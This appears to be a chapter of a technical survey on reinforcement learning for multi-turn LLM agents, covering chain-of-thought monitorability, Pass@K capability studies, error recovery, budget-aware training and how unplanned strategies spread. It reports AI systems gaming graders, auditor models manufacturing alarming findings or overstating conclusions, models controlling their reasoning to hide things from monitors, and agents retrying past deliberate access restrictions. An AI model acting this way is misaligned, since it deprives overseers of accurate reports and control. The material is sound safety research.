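Developers read an agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to learn why it acted and to catch harmful plans. A model is *monitorable* to the extent that developers can identify such features of its behaviour. If the booking agent writes the same sentence, "I should proceed carefully", both before deleting the date check and before adding the century rule, its reasoning is useless for monitoring.

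*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) identifies $I(Z;O \mid X)$, rather than the mutual information between the reasoning and the situation, as the critical quantity for a monitor. This quantity measures how much the reasoning $Z$ reveals about the model's output $O$, such as an agent's action, beyond what the situation $X$ already reveals.

Either quantity can be zero while the other is high. Suppose the booking agent picks one of two stock phrases at random, whatever the tests returned, and always submits after the first and reruns the tests after the second. This is template collapse, with $I(X;Z) = 0$, yet a monitor that knows the pattern can predict every action, so $I(Z;O \mid X)$ is 1 bit. Another agent might describe the test results accurately and then submit or rerun the tests at random, so a monitor could learn the results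 from its reasoning but could not predict the action.

Reasoning can predict an agent's action without causing it, because the same internal computation could produce both. A researcher can test for causation by editing or deleting a trained agent's reasoning and checking whether its next action changes. *RAGEN* instead compared agents trained with and without reasoning. The agents trained without it learned to play Sokoban about as well, but an agent that does write its reasoning may still use it. *RAGEN-2* similarly distinguishes template collapse from *unfaithful* reasoning, which does not reflect the real basis of a decision.

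*RAGEN-2* tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. *Monitoring Monitorability* found frontier models generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that had only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. If multi-turn RL shortens a large agent's reasoning as it did in Sokoban, monitors may have less information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for successful monitoring, one of which is that the monitor recognises harm when the reasoning reveals it.

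OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how training changes two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, since a model that can solve a task this way has less need to reveal its plans. The other is *controllability*, the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains, which it could use to hide something from a monitor.

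The first measure improves with better pretraining and with some changes in architecture. Self-evolving agents often rely on reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, both of which can increase the second measure. OpenAI's researchers call the two measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the better a base model predicts text, the more its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning.

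In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that this controllability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. The November finding that reinforcement learning can raise controllability is consistent with this, but it means developers cannot count on further training to keep it low.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The method needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training to evade a monitor and one through fine-tuning on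 synthetic documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. The method addresses reasoning that lacks the information a monitor needs, but a model could still state its next action accurately without revealing what led to it.

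## Recovery from errors and the quality of single steps

When multi-turn RL avoids collapse, it usually raises an agent's success rate. The agent may have learned to solve new tasks, or it may more reliably solve tasks that the original model solved only occasionally. What developers should do next depends on which happened. If training adds abilities, better RL will add more, but if it only improves reliability, the agent remains limited to tasks the original model could already solve.

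### Pass@K and Pass@(K,T)

Researchers separate the two possibilities by giving a model many tries. *Pass@K* is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, they generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes and calculate

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $K$ attempts that contain no success. If the booking agent succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, Pass@1 is 0.2 and Pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67. Pass@1 measures reliability, while Pass@K for a large $K$ shows how many tasks the model can solve at all.

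An agent's success also depends on how many turns it may take. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) therefore introduced *Pass@(K,T)*, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each is limited to $T$ turns. Extra attempts cannot always replace extra turns. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to look up the director and then the nationality, so attempts limited to a single search will fail unless the model already knows part of the answer.

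### The single-answer finding

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after single-answer training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each ($K=1$), but the original models overtook them as $K$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at $K=128$. They concluded that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and named multi-turn interaction as one possible way past this limit.

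Later single-answer experiments mostly agree. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised Pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered Pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training lowered Pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. When they first fine-tuned the models on a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of the models' ability, Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the original models' score.

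The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it slightly lowered Pass@32 in a model that had already been trained on solutions to the same questions, but raised it when applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that Pass@128 rose only if pre-training had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult but within reach. The limit that Yue and colleagues found is therefore common in single-answer training but not universal.

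### Do agents gain new abilities?

Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 200 questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, the trained agent solved 81 and the original model 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. On mathematics problems without tools, which the training did not cover, it solved three that the original did not and failed three that the original solved. A third model, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, solved 73 of the search questions.

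Zhu and colleagues provide broader evidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO and tested them on four benchmarks:

- Frozen Lake, here with moves that always go as intended;
- DeepCoder-MT, in which the agent submits a program, receives test results and revises it;
- BFCL, the tool-use benchmark;
- InterCode-SQL, which involves querying databases.

The trained agents solved more tasks at every $K$, up to 128. The result also held for PPO and GiGPO, for two other model families and for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar result for search agents built on GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 had before.

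Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary by what it can solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives almost any text some small probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve almost anything. In practice, researchers can only test whether the agent solves a task within a fixed number of attempts.

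In long tasks, it is especially hard to distinguish a new ability from more reliable use of existing ones. Suppose a task needs ten good steps in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds in about one in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 6% chance of solving the task at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 75%, the model succeeds in 5.6% of attempts and has a 98% chance of solving the task at least once in 64. This would look like a new ability on a benchmark, although the original model could already do every step. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis also suggests that training shifted probability towards strategies the model already had.

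### The lead disappears under short budgets

If training improved every step in this way, a trained agent should also do better when it has few turns. Zhu and colleagues fixed $K$ at 8 and varied the interaction budget. The full budget was 70 turns in Frozen Lake, 24 in BFCL and 10 in the other two benchmarks. The table shows the GRPO-trained agent's lead over the original model in percentage points.

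| Model and benchmark | 25% of budget | 50% | 75% | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Frozen Lake | −1.6 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| 4B, DeepCoder-MT | −4.8 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| 4B, BFCL | −0.5 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 4B, InterCode-SQL | 0.0 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| 8B, Frozen Lake | −2.1 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| 8B, DeepCoder-MT | −11.3 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 8B, BFCL | −1.0 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 8B, InterCode-SQL | −2.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

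With a quarter of the turn budget, the trained agent was behind in seven comparisons and level in one. With half the budget, it was ahead in all eight. Some Frozen Lake and BFCL tasks become impossible with only a quarter of the turns, but that cannot explain the reversal in DeepCoder-MT, where a correct program can pass on the first turn.

Training can also reduce the number of turns an agent takes. In *KARL*, the median length of training episodes on difficult search questions fell from 50 steps to 20 after the first round. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that a search agent's average number of tool calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1 during training while its scores rose. Both agents had generous budgets, so these results do not show how they would compare with the original models under very tight ones.

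### Comparing actions in the same situation

To test single steps directly, Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained 4-billion-parameter models in identical situations, drawn equally from both models' trajectories. They sampled 16 actions from each model in every situation and compared the average quality. In Frozen Lake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of tests the submitted program passed.

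They then repeated the comparison just after an error. In Frozen Lake, they inserted a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's action is better, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model's action is better, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
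| Trained agent's success rate when continuing from an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Original model's success rate when continuing from an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's actions were slightly worse on average than the original model's. After an error, its actions were usually better, and it went on to complete more tasks. The trained model also started episodes behind the original but overtook it in later turns.

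The inserted errors are artificial, and Zhu and colleagues call them proxies. A smaller test on BFCL used the models' own mistakes. Starting from 191 partial trajectories that contained a faulty tool call, the trained model corrected the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

The DeepCoder-MT measure may also undervalue some useful actions. A rough first program can fail most tests and still produce the feedback the agent needs to write a correct one. This objection does not apply to Frozen Lake, where the calculation accounts for later moves. But the main step-level results come from one small model on two tasks, and nobody has shown that they hold for frontier agents.

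### What changed during training

The quality of single steps declined gradually. On DeepCoder-MT, Zhu and colleagues tracked the quality of the model's next action in 512 fixed situations. During training, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. All 512 situations came from the original model's trajectories, so part of the fall may reflect situations that the trained agent seldom reaches. A likely reason for the pattern is that an outcome reward does not penalise mistakes that the agent later repairs.

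Zhu and colleagues also measured how surprising the trained agent's behaviour was to the original model on Terminal-Bench. The measure was the negative log-probability of each action, which is higher for less likely actions. It averaged 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the original model's own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. For a whole trajectory, they added up the differences between the two models' log-probabilities:

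$$\text{LLR} = \sum_t \left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is everything the agent wrote in turn $t$, including its reasoning. The sum reached about 228 for the trained agent's successful trajectories and 26 for the original model's. A clear gap remained between trajectories matched by length.

One proposed explanation is that training makes the model better at combining plausible steps into long sequences. The likelihoods are consistent with this, but they would look similar after many other kinds of training, because any model tends to give its own outputs more probability than a different model does, and the difference grows with every turn. The likelihoods therefore show that many small changes add up to a large one, but the evidence that the change is useful comes from the success rates.

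### A model with two states

A simple calculation shows how an agent can take worse steps and still complete more tasks. Suppose an agent is either on track or off track. At each step, it slips off track with probability $e$ if it was on track, and recovers with probability $r$ if it was off. If $q_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-e)\,q_t + r\,(1-q_t)$$

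In the long run, $q_t$ approaches $r/(e+r)$. Consider two agents that both start on track. Agent A slips in 10% of steps and recovers 20% of the time, while Agent B slips in 12% of steps and recovers 70% of the time.

| Steps taken | Agent A on track | Agent B on track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Long run | 0.67 | 0.85 |

A is ahead after one step, but B leads after two because its faster recovery outweighs its extra slips. Halving A's slip rate to 5% would raise its long-run figure only to 0.80. The rates are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' results, where the trained agent falls behind under short budgets and leads under long ones.

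In real agents, the two rates do not stay constant as the model assumes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running sum and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect. Such training may improve resilience, but the reasoning models' context also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, which could explain the difference.

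Evidence from longer agent tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that agents tend to persist in their errors, because success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 75.8% of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have solved about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. But across all ten models, average success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than independent errors would produce.

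Deployed agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in computer and web tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors in desktop and browser applications, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The typical recovery took two steps. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show that multi-turn RL caused the improvement. Agents that recovered from every error completed 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 18.0% for those that recovered from only some and 20.6% for those that recovered from none. One unresolved error is often enough to make a task fail, and a model with a single "off track" state does not capture this.

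### BudgetMix RL

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, *BudgetMix RL*, varies the interaction budget during training. For each group of attempts at a task, the program randomly picks a budget between 10% and 100% of the full budget, in steps of 10%. The prompt states the agent's total and remaining turns. An agent that runs out of turns before finishing receives a reward of 0, and the rest of the training stays the same. A short budget leaves little time to correct mistakes, so early actions matter more.

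The table compares success rates in percent for the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Budget | Original model | Ordinary RL | BudgetMix RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| Frozen Lake | Full | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| DeepCoder-MT | Full | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| BFCL | Full | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
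| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| InterCode-SQL | Full | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three-quarters and about 1.3 at the full budget. The quality of single actions stayed level or rose slightly during training.

These results suggest another reason for the original reversal. Ordinary training always used the full budget, so the agent never had to act differently when the prompt specified a short one. Its weakness under short budgets may come partly from a lack of practice with them, rather than being an unavoidable side effect of learning to recover.

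Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, reached a similar conclusion with newer Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld. Training with varied budgets and a reward that depended on the budget improved success, including under budgets the agents had not met in training, but stating the budget in the prompt was not enough. The agents learned to use scarce turns efficiently, making about 1.9 application calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, while an agent trained on task success alone made about one.

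Lamb and colleagues also found a possible improvement to BudgetMix, which stops each episode when the budget runs out. They let some agents continue past the limit but gave them no reward for it. Averaged over all budgets and experiments, these agents came within 3.3 points of the best method, compared with 7.6 points for agents stopped at the limit. The longer episodes give the training program more to learn from but take more computation.

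Assigning credit to individual turns can also help, but only where that credit is accurate. In Frozen Lake, rewarding each move by its exact value kept performance steady under short budgets, and GiGPO also helped. On BFCL, where no exact values exist, neither GiGPO nor PPO restored much of the lost performance.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Agent B is the worse choice when an error can't be undone, although a developer who measures only task success would prefer it. In that case, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, for A and $0.88^{10}$, or 28%, for B.

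Even when recovery is possible, B makes more mistakes than A because it is on track more often and so has more opportunities to slip. Over 100 steps, B slips about ten times and A about seven. If a few of those slips involve sending a payment or deleting a database, B can complete more tasks and still do more damage. However, A spends a third of its time off track, where its actions may also cause harm.

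*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an error whose damage can outlast an episode. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name.

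The same study used the language model Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and the agents usually ignored it. Restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would have been enough to recover in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. The sample makes recovery look rarer than it is, because it leaves out nearly all the runs in which agents recovered.

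Zhu and colleagues warn about financial and database operations, but their benchmarks score task success rather than lasting harm. BudgetMix may reduce such harm indirectly by improving single actions. However, it discourages wasted turns, and a payment to the wrong account takes no more turns than a payment to the right one. If the agent notices the mistake and pays the right account before its turn budget runs out, a grader that checks only whether the right person was paid will still give it the full reward. An agent that has learned to try again may also do so when it meets obstacles that people put there deliberately, such as access restrictions.

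## How unplanned strategies arise and spread

An outcome reward depends only on the result, so an agent may settle on a method that its developers never planned. An *emergent strategy* is a behaviour that nobody demonstrated or directly rewarded, but that becomes more common during training because it raises the reward. The term excludes behaviours that developers taught through fine-tuning examples or direct rewards, as well as side effects, which spread without raising the reward.

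Suppose that after training, the booking agent starts 40% of its attempts by writing its own test for 29 February 1900. A developer who wants to call this an emergent strategy should first find the *base rate*, which is how often the original model did this under the same conditions. If the original model wrote such a test in 5% of its attempts, training made an existing behaviour more common rather than creating a new one. The strategy can still be emergent, since reinforcement learning only reinforces behaviour that occurs. The sample of the original model's attempts has to be large, because a behaviour with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 attempts.

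The developer should also check whether the prompt tells the agent to reproduce the bug before editing. If it does, the agent may just be following instructions. Running both models without that instruction would show how much of the behaviour depends on it.

Finally, in a *removal test*, researchers prevent the trained agent from writing the test and measure how far its success rate falls. If the rate stays the same, writing the test probably accompanied success without causing it, like the repeated test run that GRPO reinforced in the group of four booking agents.

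### What search agents learned

Search-R1 is a public method for training language models to answer questions with a search engine. An agent trained this way might learn to reword its queries until it finds what it needs. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested in *CO-GRAFT* whether better queries explain the improvement from training. They object that earlier analyses counted searches or measured response length without checking whether changes in either raised accuracy.

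The researchers divided each trajectory into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the query, and writing the final answer. The trained agent and its original model then wrote one trajectory together, each controlling some of the roles and continuing from whatever the other had written. The search engine responded to each query during the run. They tested all 16 ways to assign the roles between the two models on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

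To divide the total gain among the roles, they used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory. If $v(S)$ is the accuracy when the trained agent controls the set of roles $S$, the credit for role $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(3-|S|)!}{4!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

This is the improvement from handing role $i$ to the trained agent, averaged over all the orders in which the four roles could be handed over.

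GRPO raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on NQ from 15.8% to 45.2%. Reasoning received 70% of the credit for the gain, the final answer 17%, the decision 7% and query writing 6%. Across all the GRPO agents, query writing received at most 16% (the abstract gives 15%). The 3-billion-parameter agent had little opportunity to reword its queries, since it averaged only 1.1 searches per question on NQ. The original model already averaged 0.9 with the same prompt, so training did not create the habit of searching.

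An average over all orders may not show how much the finished agent depends on a role. This dependence can be calculated directly from the study's interaction terms, which measure what combinations of roles add beyond their separate effects. The table shows how many percentage points a fully trained agent loses on NQ when the original model takes over one role.

| Agent | Total gain | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
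|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 29.4 | 24.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 19.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 | −0.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 22.7 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 31.6 | 25.7 | 19.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 |

Without the trained queries, the Qwen agents' scores fall by little more than the study's noise of about one point. The Llama agent's score falls by 11.4 points, over a third of its gain, although queries received only 15% of the credit. Its trained roles depend on one another, so each adds much more once the others are in place. Part of the loss may come from formatting, because the system ignores queries without the proper opening and closing tags. Even so, the conclusion that query writing contributes little fits the Qwen agents better than the Llama agent.

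Chandradevan and colleagues tested whether a search agent learns when it has enough evidence to stop. They replaced the agent's decisions with a fixed number of searches for every question, and the best fixed number scored within one point of the full agent. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained with PPO, the best number was one search on NQ and two on HotpotQA, while the agent itself averaged 2.1 searches on NQ. Its additional searches therefore fail the removal test. The experiment covered only two pairs of models, and the researchers chose the best number on the same questions they used to score it, which slightly favours the fixed rule.

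Some of the improvement came from better formatting. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave a well-formed answer to 79% of NQ questions. After training, it did so for all of them. Under more lenient scoring, the share of the gain attributed to the final answer fell from 38% to −5%. Exact-match grading rewards correct formatting, so the formatting improvement is not an emergent strategy.

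One unplanned strategy, answering from memory instead of searching, took over completely. The instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 1.4 searches per question on NQ to none, and its accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 32.2%. The agent trained from the base version of the same model kept searching and reached 44.2%. Reinforcement learning favours behaviours that work better at the agent's current skill level. If clumsy early searches fail more often than answers from memory, training can eliminate searching before the agent becomes good at it.

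### Declining to answer and asking questions

Rare behaviours may need help before reinforcement learning can select them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rarely declined questions it could not answer, although its developers wanted it to. They explain that "the behavior must be present before RL can reinforce it," so they first fine-tuned the model on examples in which it declined about two-thirds of the time and answered correctly in the rest.

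The team then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They discarded questions on which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward, and required at least one refusal among the responses to the harder questions. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. Declining was demonstrated and rewarded, so it does not meet the definition of an emergent strategy, but the case shows how much reinforcing a behavior depends on its base rate.

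The habit of asking questions spread in a less controlled way. Reflection trained a model on customer-service and personal-assistant tasks, some of which required follow-up questions because the simulated user did not always supply all the information at the start. After this training, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, which nobody had intended.

Reflection describes this as leakage from one kind of task to another. The helpfulness grader may also have contributed, since the report lists unnecessary follow-up questions among the common ways of gaming it. The team added penalties for unnecessary questions and for asking instead of answering, and the behaviour became less common. The penalties would have worked whatever the cause, so their success does not show why the behaviour arose.

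Self-correction also occurs at a measurable rate before training. In Zhu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the original model already repaired some of its own faulty calls, so training strengthened an existing behavior.

### How the reward changed an auditor's strategies

AI developers use language models to audit other models before release. An auditor holds long conversations with a *target* model across many scenarios and looks for concerning behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as an auditor and tracked how its strategies changed under different rewards.

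The researchers first scored each investigation separately. In one version, the targets were ordinary production models, and the score was a measure of how concerning the conversation was, taken from the auditing tool Petri. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. In another version, the researchers planted a hidden behaviour in the target through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and gave the auditor an all-or-nothing reward. This auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established.

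Rosu and Wang then switched to comparisons, in which a judge read two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decided which was better. This removes one problem with the concern score, which is that an investigation could gain from drawing a more alarming target. Comparisons alone did not prevent false alarms, so the researchers also had to include benign targets, which had no planted behaviour. In the best version, these made up half of each training batch.

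| Measure | Haiku 4.5 after training | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor slightly outscored a much larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its skill also carried over to a different set of auditing tools and to targets whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Realism roughly tripled from 4.6, although the reward did not score it separately.

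To find out what the auditors were doing, Rosu and Wang analysed 81,000 transcripts from evaluations of five training set-ups. A small model summarised the strategy in each transcript in one paragraph. A program then turned the summaries into lists of numbers, grouped similar summaries and named each group by what distinguished it from the others. This produced 14 types of strategy, which they combined into five broad categories.

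The best auditor settled on running controlled experiments, varying the scenario or the wording of a question and treating each reply as data instead of pressing the target to confess. The auditor trained on the all-or-nothing reward became aggressive and manipulative. The one trained on the concern score pressured targets into confessing or failed outright. Training against several families of target models led to a wider range of strategies, and the set-ups with benign targets had fewer of these failures.

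Different rewards led to different strategies, so the rewards evidently influenced which strategies spread. Whether controlled experimentation counts as emergent depends on whether the judge gave careful experiments higher scores for their own sake. If it did, the reward reinforced the method directly. It would help to stop the trained auditor from varying its questions and measure whether it still found the planted behaviour. The categories also rest on a model's summaries, which may make an auditor's method seem more orderly than it was.

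### A simple selection rule

A short calculation shows how quickly a behaviour can spread. Let $p$ be the share of trajectories that contain some trait, such as a particular strategy, and let $\Delta$ be the average reward of trajectories with the trait minus the average reward of those without it. Suppose training changes the probability of each trajectory $\tau$ in proportion to its current probability and its advantage:

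$$\frac{d\pi(\tau)}{dt} = \eta\,\pi(\tau)\left[R(\tau) - \bar R\right]$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward over all trajectories, $t$ counts training steps and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Adding up this equation over the trajectories with the trait gives $dp/dt = \eta\,p\,(\bar R_1 - \bar R)$, where $\bar R_1$ is their average reward. Since $\bar R = p\bar R_1 + (1-p)\bar R_0$, with $\bar R_0$ the average for the other trajectories, the difference $\bar R_1 - \bar R$ equals $(1-p)\Delta$. Therefore

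$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

A trait grows slowly while it is rare, fastest when half the trajectories have it, and slowly again when nearly all do. If $\Delta$ stays constant, the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rises by $\eta\Delta$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, that is 0.03 per step. A trait that starts in 1% of trajectories has log-odds of −4.6, so it takes about 153 steps to reach 50%, where the log-odds are 0. Its share is 4% after 50 steps, 17% after 100, and 80% after 200. A developer who inspects a few dozen trajectories early in training could easily miss a trait that most trajectories will soon have.

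The rule also explains why benign targets can change which strategies an auditor learns. Suppose that overstating its findings earns an auditor 0.2 more on targets with a planted behaviour and 0.6 less on benign ones. If a fraction $b$ of the targets are benign, the average advantage of overstating is

$$\Delta = 0.2\,(1-b) - 0.6\,b$$

This is positive when $b$ is below 25%, so overstatement spreads. At 50% it is −0.2, and overstatement becomes rarer. The numbers are invented, but they show that changing the mix of tasks can reverse selection even when the grader stays the same.

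### Why rare traits can take much longer

The rule assumes that training can adjust each trajectory's probability separately. A model's parameters do not allow this. In the simplest alternative, a single parameter $\theta$ determines whether the trait appears, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)\Delta$. A change in $\theta$ then changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, so an ordinary gradient step gives

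$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

A rare trait is now at a disadvantage both because it contributes little to the gradient and because its probability barely changes when $\theta$ does. The table shows the steps needed to reach 50%, again with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.3$.

| Starting share | Simple rule | One-parameter gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 443 |
| 1% | 153 | 3,606 |
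| 0.1% | 230 | 33,760 |

The step size means something different in each model, so the times are best compared within each column. Starting at 1% instead of 10% roughly doubles the time under the simple rule and multiplies it by eight under the gradient. Real models have many parameters and need not follow either curve. In both toy models, however, traits that start out common have an advantage, which Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

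Both equations also describe averages, but rare traits depend heavily on chance. A trait with a share of 1% appears in only 7.7% of GRPO groups of eight. If the few trajectories that contain it happen to fail, training makes it rarer. Very large training runs reduce the effect of chance. Reflection generated more than 100 million trajectories in four weeks, enough to expect about 100 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts.

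### Trait Selection Decomposition

In a real training run, several training pressures can change a trait's frequency at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), a formal framework for describing and measuring these pressures. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested TSD in several reinforcement-learning pipelines. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about how traits spread with measurements, so that developers can find and address the pressure behind a misaligned trait.

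The policy gradient shows why the simple rule is not enough for this purpose. Let $m(\tau)$ be 1 if a trajectory has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $A(\tau')$ be the advantage of a trajectory $\tau'$ used in training. For a small gradient step, the trait's share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'}\left[(m(\tau) - p)\;K(\tau,\tau')\;A(\tau')\right]$$

where

$$K(\tau,\tau') = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau')$$

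The factor $K$ measures how much an update that makes $\tau'$ more likely also makes $\tau$ more likely. If every trajectory could change independently, with $K(\tau,\tau) = 1/\pi(\tau)$ and all other values zero, the expression would reduce to $\eta\,p(1-p)\Delta$. In a language model, the other values are not zero, so an update on a customer-service task can make follow-up questions more common in ordinary conversation, even if they earn no reward there.

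A strategy's advantage $\Delta$ also depends on what else the agent can do, although the simple rule holds it fixed. Better queries helped the Llama agent far more when combined with its trained reasoning and decisions. The advantage can shrink as the alternatives improve, or as an opponent adapts in self-play.

A positive $\Delta$ also doesn't show that the trait caused the higher reward. In the group of four booking agents, the useless repeated test run appeared only in the successful attempt, so its $\Delta$ was 1. The century rule appeared in one success and one failure, so its $\Delta$ was 0.5. With more attempts, this accidental difference would tend to disappear. But if strong attempts regularly share a useless habit, such as a long opening plan, the correlation lasts and the habit can keep spreading.

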